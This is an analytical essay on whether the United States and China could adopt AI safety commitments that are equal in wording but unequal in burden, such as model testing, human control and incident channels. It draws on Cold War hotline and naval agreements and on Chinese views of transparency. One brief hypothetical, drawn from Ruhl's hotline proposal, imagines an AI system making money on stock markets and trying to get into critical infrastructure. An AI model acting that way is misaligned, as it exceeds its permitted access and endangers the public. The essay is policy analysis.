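# Procedural reciprocity in AI agreements between technologically unequal powers

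## What is an AI promise that is equal in form but not in content?

Procedural reciprocity is an exchange in which two states accept the same procedural commitments, whatever their capabilities, and each decides how to carry them out. A procedural commitment is a promise to follow a process without guaranteeing its outcome. For example, an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) might say that "each party shall test its most capable models before release." Both governments would make the same promise, but neither would have to guarantee that its models will pass or share its test results with the other. The main candidates for such promises are the United States and China, which build the world's most advanced AI systems and whose officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. American systems are currently stronger, so the same promise would require different things of each country.

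Suppose the state with the more capable AI systems has five laboratories that each release a top model four times a year. Its government must arrange twenty rounds of testing a year, and in each round the testers look for abilities that no earlier model had, using methods they partly have to invent. The trailing state has two laboratories that each release one model a year, so it needs only two rounds. Its models do roughly what foreign models did months earlier, and its testers can copy published methods.

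*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) contrasts three established American frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) with a more distributed industry in China. The government of the trailing country may therefore have more companies to supervise than the government of the leading one, each with a weaker model.

The sentence also leaves "test" and "release" open to interpretation. A test could last an afternoon or three months. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs standard tests on AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at its low effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. A state that tested its model only at the low setting would have kept its promise, but it would have seen much weaker performance than its users could get. If a company uses a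 model only internally, the duty to test might never apply, because the model might not count as released.

### Wording, burden and information

Equal wording is the easiest kind of equality to check, since anyone can read the text. But it shows little about the burden each side accepts to keep its word, in money, staff, computing power and delay.

In the example above, the leading state carries the larger burden in absolute terms. The trailing state may still carry the larger one relative to its means, because it has fewer of the chips and specialists that testing requires. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times the computing power of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Negotiators who wanted to even out the burden would have to make the wording unequal, for example by exempting smaller developers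 or requiring the richer state to pay for tests.

Under the bare clause, each side learns only that the other has promised to test. If the parties add a duty to share information about systems, tests or incidents, the wording can be the same for both states while the information they exchange differs in value. The leading state's reports would describe abilities that the trailing state has not yet built. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, warns that in some areas working out how to test for an ability is close to working out how to create it. The trailing state's reports would mostly show how far behind it is, which its leaders may be just as unwilling to reveal.

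Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. American testers can therefore examine those models as closely as they like without any agreement. The companies at the top of Artificial Analysis's ranking do not release their weights, so Chinese testers can query the leading American models but not inspect their parameters. Keeping test results secret thus protects the leading state's models more than the trailing state's open-weight models.

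### Duties to try and duties to deliver

International lawyers distinguish between obligations of result and obligations of conduct, a distinction that seems to fit this problem, though imperfectly. An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a specified outcome, while an obligation of conduct requires it to work towards one. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* gives the standard example of a doctor, who must treat a patient as well as she can but is not responsible for every patient she fails to cure.

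The terms "obligation of conduct" and "obligation of result" have changed meaning. Longobardo's *Is the Duty to Prevent Genocide an Obligation of Result* traces them to Roberto Ago, who drafted rules on state responsibility for the UN's International Law Commission in the 1970s. For Ago, an obligation of conduct required a particular course of action, and a state breached it simply by acting differently. An obligation of result required a particular outcome but let the state choose the means. Courts later adopted a different usage from the civil law countries of continental Europe, where an obligation of conduct requires best efforts. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that states must use all means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide, but need not succeed.

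A duty to test is an obligation of conduct in Ago's sense, but in today's sense it looks more like an obligation of result. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) classifies the duties to compile emission inventories and publish national programmes as obligations of result, because a state either produces the document or does not. By the same reasoning, a state either tested the model before release or did not. A procedural commitment can therefore be quite strict about testing without requiring that the model be safe, which is the purpose of testing.

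That strictness has a practical advantage, because the promise to test is broken on the day the company releases an untested model, whether or not anyone comes to harm. In the 2007 case the Court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if a genocide takes place. Longobardo objects that this makes no sense for a duty of effort, and the objection seems right. But a state that had promised only to "prevent AI accidents" could still cite the Court's reading and insist that nobody may accuse it before an accident happens.

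In the 2025 opinion, the judges also described due diligence, the standard for duties of effort, as requiring measures that "vary depending on each State's respective capabilities". A promise of best efforts can therefore require more of the stronger state even when both states make it in identical words. The climate treaties also contain an express principle of differentiated responsibilities, which an AI agreement might lack. The judges held too that a state does not fulfil a duty to adopt policies by adopting them as a "mere formality"; the policies must be able to achieve the goal. Applied to AI, this would rule out tests too weak to find anything. Governments can remove most of this protection by including a self-judging clause, wording such as "as it deems necessary" that lets each party decide for itself what the duty requires.

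Among existing treaties, the Paris Agreement on climate change comes closest to this pattern. The International Court of Justice treated the preparation of a national climate contribution as an obligation of result for every party, rich or poor. Each state chooses the content of its own contribution, though the Court called this discretion limited. Unlike an AI testing clause, which can let states keep their results to themselves, the agreement requires states to communicate their contributions to one another.

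All this applies fully only to binding treaties. A joint statement by two presidents cannot be the basis for a court case, and Sheehan thinks binding reciprocal action by the United States and China is unlikely. The distinction still helps readers of such a statement separate what the governments have promised to do from the outcome the public may think they have promised.

### What each side gets in return

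The usual vocabulary for exchange between governments comes from *Reciprocity in international relations* (International Organization, 1986), by the political scientist Robert Keohane. Its abstract defines specific reciprocity as "exchanges of items of equivalent value between specified partners". Two countries practise it when they cut tariffs by amounts they consider equal in value. In diffuse reciprocity, the partners measure equivalence less strictly, may see one another as members of a group, and rely on norms of obligation. Keohane adapted the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who distinguished economic exchange, where the parties specify the benefits precisely and need no trust, from social exchange, where they do somewhat indefinite favours within a general pattern of obligation.

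Procedural reciprocity combines features of specific and diffuse reciprocity. As in specific reciprocity, there are two named partners, each signs because the other signs, and either can point to the text if the other stops. As in diffuse reciprocity, the things exchanged are not of equal value and nobody tries to measure their value. In the example, one side's twenty rounds of testing at the frontier are exchanged for the other's two rounds behind it. Diffuse reciprocity makes this imbalance bearable through group membership and a sense of obligation, which rivals lack. Only the sentence they both signed is equivalent, so a government that comes to feel it is giving more than it gets can appeal neither to an agreed measure of value nor to goodwill. Despite this weakness, the form is attractive because the two sides can agree without first settling how much stronger one of them is.

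"Procedural reciprocity" does not appear to be an established term for this, either in arms control or in the study of international relations. Keohane names the specific and the diffuse kind and no procedural one. The practice is older than the label, and several neighbouring arrangements do have settled names or well-known examples:

- Equal limits put the same ceiling on both sides' forces. Arms control of this sort can help secure reciprocity in force reductions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*.
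- Unequal limits put different ceilings on different states. The Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets for 37 developed and transition countries and the European Union, and none for developing countries.
- In a one-sided concession, one state restrains itself without a return promise. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, includes among its examples a moratorium on direct-ascent anti-satellite tests that began as a unilateral act and became a multilateral effort.

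Sheehan proposes a looser arrangement than any of these, called "AI safety in parallel". Each government takes the safety measures it judges to be in its own interest, whatever the other does, and the two compare notes. On this view, it matters far more that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they agree to do the same things. The argument has force, since a duty that both sides perform badly helps nobody. But parallel action gives neither side a commitment to hold the other to, whereas a shared procedure creates one that a government can be caught breaking, provided someone is able to check.

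### How large the gap is

Artificial Analysis combines results from nine sets of tasks, in coding, science, office work and general knowledge, into a single score called the Intelligence Index. When it introduced version 5 on October 27, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46. By December 8, Huxiu reported, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 was 18 points ahead of the new Chinese leader, MiniMax-M4. The gap between the top model and the best Chinese model had been 4 points in January. MiniMax-M4 ranked twelfth with 47 points, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places.

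Part of that widening comes from a change in the index. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader under the previous version and 12 points behind under version 5. The new version draws 60 percent of its weight from tests with private questions or withheld answers, which developers cannot train on, so it is probably the better guide, but the January and December figures are not directly comparable. The increase from 12 points to 18 is easier to trust because it happened within version 5, over about six weeks in which the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

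Other observers had described a much closer race shortly before. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put the gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". Both reports predate version 5. A negotiator who relied on them would have prepared for talks between near equals but faced a clear American lead by December. Any agreement that depends on the size of the gap can go out of date within weeks of being signed, which is one practical reason to prefer duties that apply whatever the size.

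The figures also show how much the word "its" in the testing clause can matter. If the two governments had instead agreed to test every model that scores 51 or more on the index, the same wording would have covered at least ten American models and no Chinese ones on December 8. "Its most capable models" gives each state a duty at any level of ability. The drawback is that the trailing state spends effort testing models that may be less dangerous than foreign ones already on sale.

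Which country leads depends on the field as well as the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind overall but ranked first on one of the nine sets, the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0. China arguably leads in regulation. Sheehan credits it with the world's most extensive and detailed AI rules, including mandatory registration and testing of models, but thinks the United States may currently lead in developing the tests and safeguards themselves. The state with the weaker models could therefore start with the better administrative system for keeping a promise to test.

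### Testing, human control and incident channels

Three kinds of promise between Washington and Beijing can be equal in form but not in content. One is a promise to run safety evaluations, which test an AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or test the strength of its safeguards. The most obvious inequality is the burden, which grows with the number and novelty of a country's models.

Another is human control, a requirement that people make or can override specified decisions. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the two countries have already agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions on nuclear weapons. The exact meaning of such a promise is disputed, and two governments can sign the same words with different systems in mind, even though the promise can seem easy for both to keep.

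The last is an incident channel, a standing line between named contacts for warnings and questions about AI accidents or misuse, like the one the United States announced with China in 2026. Setting up the line takes few resources. The inequality is in the information shared, since a warning about a failure in a leading laboratory may also reveal to a rival what that laboratory has built. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1971, when they promised to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents.

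## How did earlier security agreements set equal duties for unequal sides?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement in Washington on September 30, 1971. This short treaty covers nuclear weapons that might go off, or seem to go off, by mistake. Both governments accepted the same duties under it, and neither had to show the other its safeguards. Multilateral treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Convention on Nuclear Safety also set equal duties for unequal states, but an agreement between two nuclear rivals is a closer model for the United States and China.

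The treaty came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where the two governments were trying to cap their long-range nuclear forces. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, the delegations set up two working groups alongside the main talks. One dealt with exchanging information after a nuclear incident, the other with improving the direct line between the capitals. The two sides were able to agree on procedures eight months before the main talks produced limits on missiles in May 1972.

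### The 1971 agreement, article by article

Under Article 1, each party undertakes to maintain and improve its existing arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, "as it deems necessary". This clause is self-judging, and the word "existing" means each side starts from whatever it already has. A government with poor safeguards could keep the promise by judging them adequate, and it is hard to think of anything short of dismantling them that would clearly break it. Article 1 does not require either government to describe its locks or launch codes to the other, so neither side gained any new knowledge about the other's weapons from it.

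Articles 2 to 5 work differently, because particular events set off the duties.

| Article | Event | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war | Notify the other party immediately. The weapon's owner must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. |
| 3 | Missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference, in a way that could create a risk of nuclear war | Notify the other party immediately |
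| 4 | A planned missile launch that will go beyond national territory in the direction of the other party | Notify the other party in advance |
| 5 | Any other unexplained nuclear incident | Act so as to reduce the chance of misinterpretation. Each party may also give or request information when it thinks this is warranted. |

Articles 2, 3 and 5 require no messages in a year without incidents. After an incident, the message concerns only that event and need not describe the rest of the arsenal. A state with more weapons and more test launches will have more occasions to notify.

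Articles 2 and 3 also leave more to each government's judgement than they seem to. The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the government that knows about the event decides whether it could. An accident deep inside a country, which no foreign sensor would pick up, might easily seem to fall below that threshold. Article 4 is stricter. A launch has a date and a direction, and missile warning systems exist to detect launches towards their own country, so the other side would probably notice if it had not been told. But Article 4 is narrow in scope. As the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* points out, earlier agreements covered some strategic missile launches but not all. The two governments signed that agreement in 1988, seventeen years later.

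Article 6 of the treaty makes the hotline the main route for urgent messages. Article 7 provides for consultations "as mutually agreed" but sets no timetable. Article 8 gives the treaty unlimited duration, and Article 9 brings it into force on signature. The treaty does not require inspections or reports on safeguards, and it sets no penalties.

### The hotline of 1963

Article 6 relied on a line that was then eight years old. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, messages between the leaders travelled slowly. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled handing telegrams to a runner and praying that he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

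That December the United States proposed a direct link, and the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on June 20, 1963. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* reproduces the State Department's account of the agreement. Each government was responsible for the link on its own territory, for keeping it running and for delivering messages promptly to its head of government. An annex settled the route, the costs and the exchange of equipment. The link was a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier.

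These duties cover the equipment and the delivery of messages, but do not oblige a leader to call or answer. The American working paper had argued that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance the situations in which the link might be used, so the two sides never had to agree on what counts as a crisis. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used the line to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements in the Mediterranean. Leaders used it again during the 1973 war. The governments agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

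### Rules for ships and aircraft

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 goes further than either of these because it sets rules of behaviour. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped one another and aircraft made mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew, while making close passes over an American aircraft carrier. The agreement requires ships to keep out of the other side's formations and use accepted signals. Ships may not simulate attacks or shine lights at the other side's bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement does not affect the size, weaponry or structure of either fleet.

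The agreement also sets procedures for both navies. Each gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés pass on information about incidents, and officers from both sides meet every year to review how the rules are working.

Both navies accepted the same terms, but these suited the American navy better. Moscow wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, which the American navy opposed. The historian Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, argues that agreement was possible only because the Soviet side gave way, with a promise that the two could return to the question. They had not settled it by 2017. The agreement also has no rules for encounters between submarines, at American insistence, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

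Incidents probably became less frequent after the agreement, but the agreement may not have caused all of the drop. Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012) gives the only before-and-after figures, a fall from one hundred a year to forty within two years, taken from a 2009 article by a retired admiral. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes a substantial drop over the first decade, without numbers, and in 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said the frequency was "way down" from the 1960s. However, Redden and Saunders's *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (2012) points out that incidents had already fallen markedly from late 1968 through 1969, when no agreement existed, and risen again in 1970. Relations between the superpowers were also improving when the agreement took effect.

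The annual meetings provide better evidence because they show what followed from complaints. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, quotes Lehman's 1983 account. When the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a meeting, "those practices stopped". When Soviet officers complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman was defending his own department's policy, but he was also admitting that its pilots had given cause for complaint.

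The meetings nearly lapsed in 1980. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the United States counted eight incidents around the American ship *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. The head of the American navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow in May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued that postponement would let the Soviets claim a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The delegation went but declined the lavish social programme.

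As relations worsened further, the agreement became the only direct contact between the two militaries, according to the dissertation *Cold War at sea*. Some dangerous encounters still occurred. In February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in the Black Sea, where the Americans were challenging a Soviet territorial claim. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a later book by Winkler, mentions more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the American navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies.

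### Near-equals at sea

The Soviet Union showed little interest in rules for encounters while its navy was weak. Until about 1960 it had a coastal fleet, and most of the dangerous incidents involved American aircraft gathering intelligence around, and sometimes over, Soviet territory. It turned down the first American approaches about incidents at sea in 1968. When it agreed to talk in late 1970, it had just held an exercise with more than 200 ships.

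Pedrozo counts twenty-five Soviet cruisers against nine American ones at the time, and says the Soviets had the largest submarine force in the world. He judges that the two navies were equal overall, although the Americans still had better technology and more carriers. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the American navy, was more pessimistic. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), he told a Senate committee in March 1971 that in a conventional war with the Soviet navy "we would lose". He was speaking to the senators who set his budget, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

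Redden and Saunders attribute the agreement partly to the two sides having come to do the same things. Soviet spy ships and aircraft now worked off the American coasts much as American ones worked around the Soviet Union, and each side could harass the other's, so a rule against harassment protected both. They name two other causes, improved political relations and the fear that an incident might escalate, and think this fear was probably the most important. Soviet leaders also worried that inexperienced young captains far from home might blunder into a confrontation.

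The naval agreement is therefore weak evidence that equal rules can satisfy unequal powers. The hotline is stronger evidence, because in 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, though that lead had narrowed by 1971. But a hotline requires little of either side, and each side could already do the other terrible damage. Equal procedures seem to have been acceptable where they imposed little burden and revealed little, or where both sides were exposed to the same danger.

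### American and Chinese channels since 1998

In January 1998, when American forces were far stronger than Chinese ones, the two governments signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air. Later that year they set up a hotline between Beijing and Washington, and in 2008 they added a telephone link between their defence ministries. In 2014 the ministries added two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on rules of behaviour for air and maritime encounters.

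The gap between the two navies was still wide when American officers debated whether to offer China an agreement modeled on the 1972 one. Pedrozo, who had advised on the 1998 negotiations, counted 102 large American surface warships to China's 75, 71 submarines to 60, and 11 aircraft carriers to none. He opposed the idea partly because it would make the American navy treat China's "as an equal". He also objected that an agreement between navies would not cover the fishery and oceanographic agencies that had carried out most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009.

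The 1998 maritime agreement is vaguer than its Soviet-American counterpart and at first had no detailed rules for encounters. Redden and Saunders found that American officers wanted to use the meetings to work out procedures for keeping ships and aircraft apart, while Chinese officers wanted to discuss wider political and military questions. The agreement's first serious test came on April 1, 2001, when a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Military contacts generally stopped for more than a year, but officials discussed the collision at a special maritime meeting in Guam that September and another in Beijing in December.

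The defence telephone link has a mixed record. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) describes a multistep procedure in which one capital requests a joint call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. David Sedney, the American official who negotiated the link, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings, but when the subject was sensitive, they promised to consult their leaders and nothing followed. In March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea, an American call went unanswered, and officials from the two militaries spoke about 24 hours later.

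A 24-hour delay is within the time the 2008 agreement allows, so China may have followed the agreed procedure while the Americans waited a day for an explanation they wanted at once. This is the weakness of a procedural commitment in a crisis, and a shorter deadline would have reduced it.

At least one success has been reported. In 2020 American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the link to reassure his counterpart. Publicly announced refusals are easier to find than private calls that eased tensions, and Ruhl warns that most crisis communications are classified, which makes it hard to judge how well hotlines work.

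In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China responded by shutting down several dialogues, including the maritime meetings. In November the two presidents agreed to resume some of their governments' talks. On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the defence ministers, according to a statement in the South China Morning Post, but China declined. The United States had itself cancelled a visit to Beijing that weekend by Secretary of State Antony Blinken.

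The American and Chinese defence chiefs were speaking again by April 2024 (Robertson, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, 2024). In 2026, maritime officials from the two countries met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November. In Shanghai they reviewed how both sides had carried out the memorandum on encounters that year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

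### Why calls went unanswered

American officials tend to see a hotline as a safety device that should work whatever the state of relations. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, accused China in 2023 of opening and closing channels to show its pleasure or displeasure. Others put less weight on bad faith. The analyst Bonnie Glaser argued that the two countries disagree about what a military hotline is for. Fortune described a Chinese system in which political leaders consult slowly and generals cannot talk to a rival on their own authority.

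China's defence ministry said it refused the balloon call because shooting down a civilian airship was irresponsible and "did not create the due atmosphere" for dialogue, in the words of its spokesman Tan Kefei (Mo, 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*). Fortune reported that Chinese leaders also suspect Americans of using hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation. On that view, answering the phone straight after the shooting would have helped the United States.

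The United States and China have a similar disagreement about surveillance off the Chinese coast. The American military regards surveillance flights and surveys within 200 nautical miles of the coast as lawful and routine, and China regards them as illegal and threatening. The American analysts Redden and Saunders infer that China used risky manoeuvres to discourage these operations. If so, a procedure that made encounters safe would have deprived China of a means of pressure. China could not run comparable operations near the United States at the time, so the procedure would have protected far more American missions than Chinese ones.

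The argument that inequality caused part of the trouble is persuasive about the surveillance disputes, but it does not explain when the channels opened and closed. The gap between the two militaries changed slowly, while the talks stopped and restarted within months, usually after a political quarrel or a meeting of presidents. Redden and Saunders expected China's interests to shift over ten to fifteen years as its navy grew, yet China suspended the maritime meetings ten years after they wrote, when its fleet was much stronger. Americans also mixed safety talks with politics, as their debate over the 1980 review shows.

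The American and Chinese governments still describe their talks differently. When their crisis communication group met in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) stressed practical measures and additional channels. The Chinese ministry's statement, in Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), began with carrying out the two presidents' consensus, then mentioned avoiding miscalculation. In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping argued more practically that the two sides should regularly refine their rules because unintended incidents could have wider consequences.

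### A proposal to copy the model for AI

In June 2024, shortly after the Geneva talks on AI, Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, proposed that the United States and China borrow from the agreements of 1963 and 1971. He suggested a hotline for incidents with civilian and military AI systems, or an explicit agreement to discuss such incidents over existing communication lines. He also proposed an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", which could require each government to notify the other of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI.

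He gave two examples of calls that such a line might carry. An American autonomous craft might lose contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the American military would want China to know that the craft's movements were unintended. Or China might learn that a laboratory in another country had trained a system that was making money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, leaving the two governments minutes to respond together.

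The idea had support on both sides. An American government commission on AI had already suggested an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 naval rules, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had cited those rules as a model for managing competition. Ruhl also thought talks on incidents could avoid the subject of American export controls on chips.

His plan adopts the 1971 duties to notify but omits Article 1, the duty to maintain safeguards, even though that is the closest parallel to a promise to test AI systems. Missile launches and training runs are also less alike than they seem. A country's warning systems can detect a missile launched towards it, so advance notice mostly explains what that country would see anyway. A training run takes place inside data centres, so notice of one could reveal plans that a rival did not know about, and the rival would have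 more trouble telling whether a notice was missing.

Ruhl acknowledged that China had ignored crisis lines before, but thought this was an even stronger reason to build the habit of using them. The United States and the Soviet Union had developed that habit because of the Cuban missile crisis, and he did not want to wait for an AI disaster before the United States and China did the same. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

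## Why might a trailing state accept or refuse equal procedures?

For more than thirty years, Chinese officials and scholars have argued that military transparency favours the strong. They say that if two unequal states reveal the same facts about their forces, the weaker one exposes its weaknesses while the stronger one only advertises its strength. They developed this argument about nuclear weapons, and Chinese scholars now make related points about AI. The argument gives a trailing state reason to accept a promise to test its models in private, but to distrust any agreement that might later oblige it to share the results.

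### Why disclosure costs the weaker side more

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, explains why China kept details of its nuclear arsenal secret. When he wrote, estimates put the arsenal at no more than 300 warheads. China's land-based missiles were usually off alert, and it could not build quiet submarines. An enemy that struck first might have destroyed the whole force, so China relied on enemies being unsure they could find every missile. Publishing the exact number of warheads and their locations would have reduced that uncertainty and made a disarming strike easier to plan.

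Chinese scholars told their American counterparts that the United States could safely publish the size of its arsenal because it was so large. Britain and France had small arsenals, but they could also publish their missile numbers because each kept at least one quiet submarine on patrol. The argument applies only to forces that survive by hiding, which only some weak states have.

Wu thought China should keep only some facts about its arsenal secret: exact numbers, storage sites, and the precise range, accuracy and guidance of its missiles. He saw no harm in revealing the arsenal's rough size, and thought news of missile tests could even strengthen deterrence. He wanted China to publish an upper limit on its warheads, and complained that officials classified too much and rarely declassified anything.

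Lu Yin, a researcher at the Chinese military's National Defence University, said in 2009 that stronger countries use transparency to pressure or even bully weaker ones (Kardon 2010, *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*). Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng, two Chinese scholars whom Wu cites, describe a "dilemma of transparency" in which the weaker state suffers whether it discloses or refuses. They think the United States gains most when a rival rejects its demands, because it can then discredit the rival and do more to contain it.

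Oriana Skylar Mastro, an American political scientist, found similar reasoning in more than 100 authoritative Chinese sources. The writers saw the United States as dangerous because its power was declining, and believed that transparency made war more likely while power was shifting. They also thought transparency gave an opponent operational advantages and that only the strong could use it to deter.

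Chinese representatives have argued for unequal duties, with the heavier ones on the stronger state. In 1993 Peng Qingyuan, a member of China's legislature, told an international meeting of parliamentarians that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals should disclose first, and that nobody should demand the same measures of every country.

### The white paper of November 2025

The Chinese government restated its position in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, which its State Council Information Office published on November 27, 2025. It was the government's first white paper on arms control in twenty years. The government wrote that states should practise nuclear transparency voluntarily and "in accordance with their national conditions", and that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present. It described its own pledge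 never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical transparency measure. It also argued that nuclear states differ too much for any single risk-reduction measure to suit them all, and that those with the largest arsenals have a special responsibility to disarm.

China's rejection of universal measures seems to rule out identical duties. But a promise that each state carries out in its own way would meet China's demand that action be voluntary and suited to national conditions. Procedural reciprocity therefore fits the Chinese position better than common limits or intrusive inspections would, provided that neither side can use it to demand results.

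In the white paper's chapter on outer space, cyberspace and military AI, the State Council Information Office calls for human control of weapons systems and for ways to respond to risks. It opposes technology barriers that keep countries from developing AI for peaceful purposes, and rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules written by blocs of countries.

Foreign analysts disagree about how much has changed. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) saw a possible opening for voluntary risk reduction as China becomes more confident that its arsenal could survive a first strike. He cited a 2025 article in which Wu made the same case. But in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry (2025) concluded that Beijing uses selective transparency to look responsible without accepting the same constraints as others.

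The premise that China is weak is also becoming harder to sustain. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reported an American intelligence allegation that China had put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. Semafor cites a projection that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also summarises an article by Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, who attributed the build-up largely to a belief that perceived Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness.

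Zhao (2020), in *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation*, noted that China's newer, more mobile forces depended less on secrecy about their exact numbers. He suggested that China reveal the overall size of its arsenal if the United States agreed to discuss missile defence. In 2010, Kardon had expected China to become more open as it grew stronger. Yet China's official wording in 2025 is close to what it told a nuclear treaty conference in 2010. Chinese leaders may still feel vulnerable, perhaps because of American missile defences, or weakness may never have been their only reason for secrecy.

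There is evidence for other reasons. Wu mentions a closed political culture and security habits left over from more dangerous decades. *View From Beijing* (Zhao, 2020) describes an old Chinese fear that strong states use arms control to extract concessions from weak ones. Zhao also thought that Chinese leaders could not risk being seen to start talks under American pressure. By 2024, according to *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024), Chinese officials were saying that China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before taking up nuclear issues.

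### What China has disclosed

China accepts some disclosure. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and the government says no other member has received more. During negotiations over the convention, China wanted tighter constraints on inspectors than the United States did. Wu reports that their positions later reversed, with the US Senate adding restrictions when it ratified the convention and Chinese officials and companies welcoming inspections. The convention's rules apply to every member, and China does not rely on hidden chemical weapons for its defence the way it relies on hidden missiles for its nuclear deterrent.

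China and Russia also have an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches. Russia has a far larger nuclear arsenal, so China accepted this equal procedure as the weaker side. In September 2024, China notified "relevant countries" before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. It also registers its space objects and sends other states re-entry notices and collision alerts. Other major powers could detect most of these events with their own sensors, so the notices probably reveal little and make a misreading less likely.

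China's nuclear exchanges with the United States in the 1980s and 1990s are the hardest case to reconcile with the argument from weakness. American visitors saw almost all of the facilities where China developed nuclear weapons, as well as its test sites. According to Wu, the hosts knew that some of the visitors were intelligence officers. China was much weaker then than it is today, but it trusted the United States more. The exchanges stopped after the Cox Report, published by Congress in 1999, accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

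Unequal power alone does not explain Chinese refusals. China has opened up to stronger states when relations were good and accepted outside inspection when it would not expose anything China needed to hide. The military hotline calls that Chinese officials left unanswered came when relations were bad. This suggests that for an AI agreement, the state of relations and the kind of information requested may matter as much as the size of the power gap.

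### From warheads to AI models

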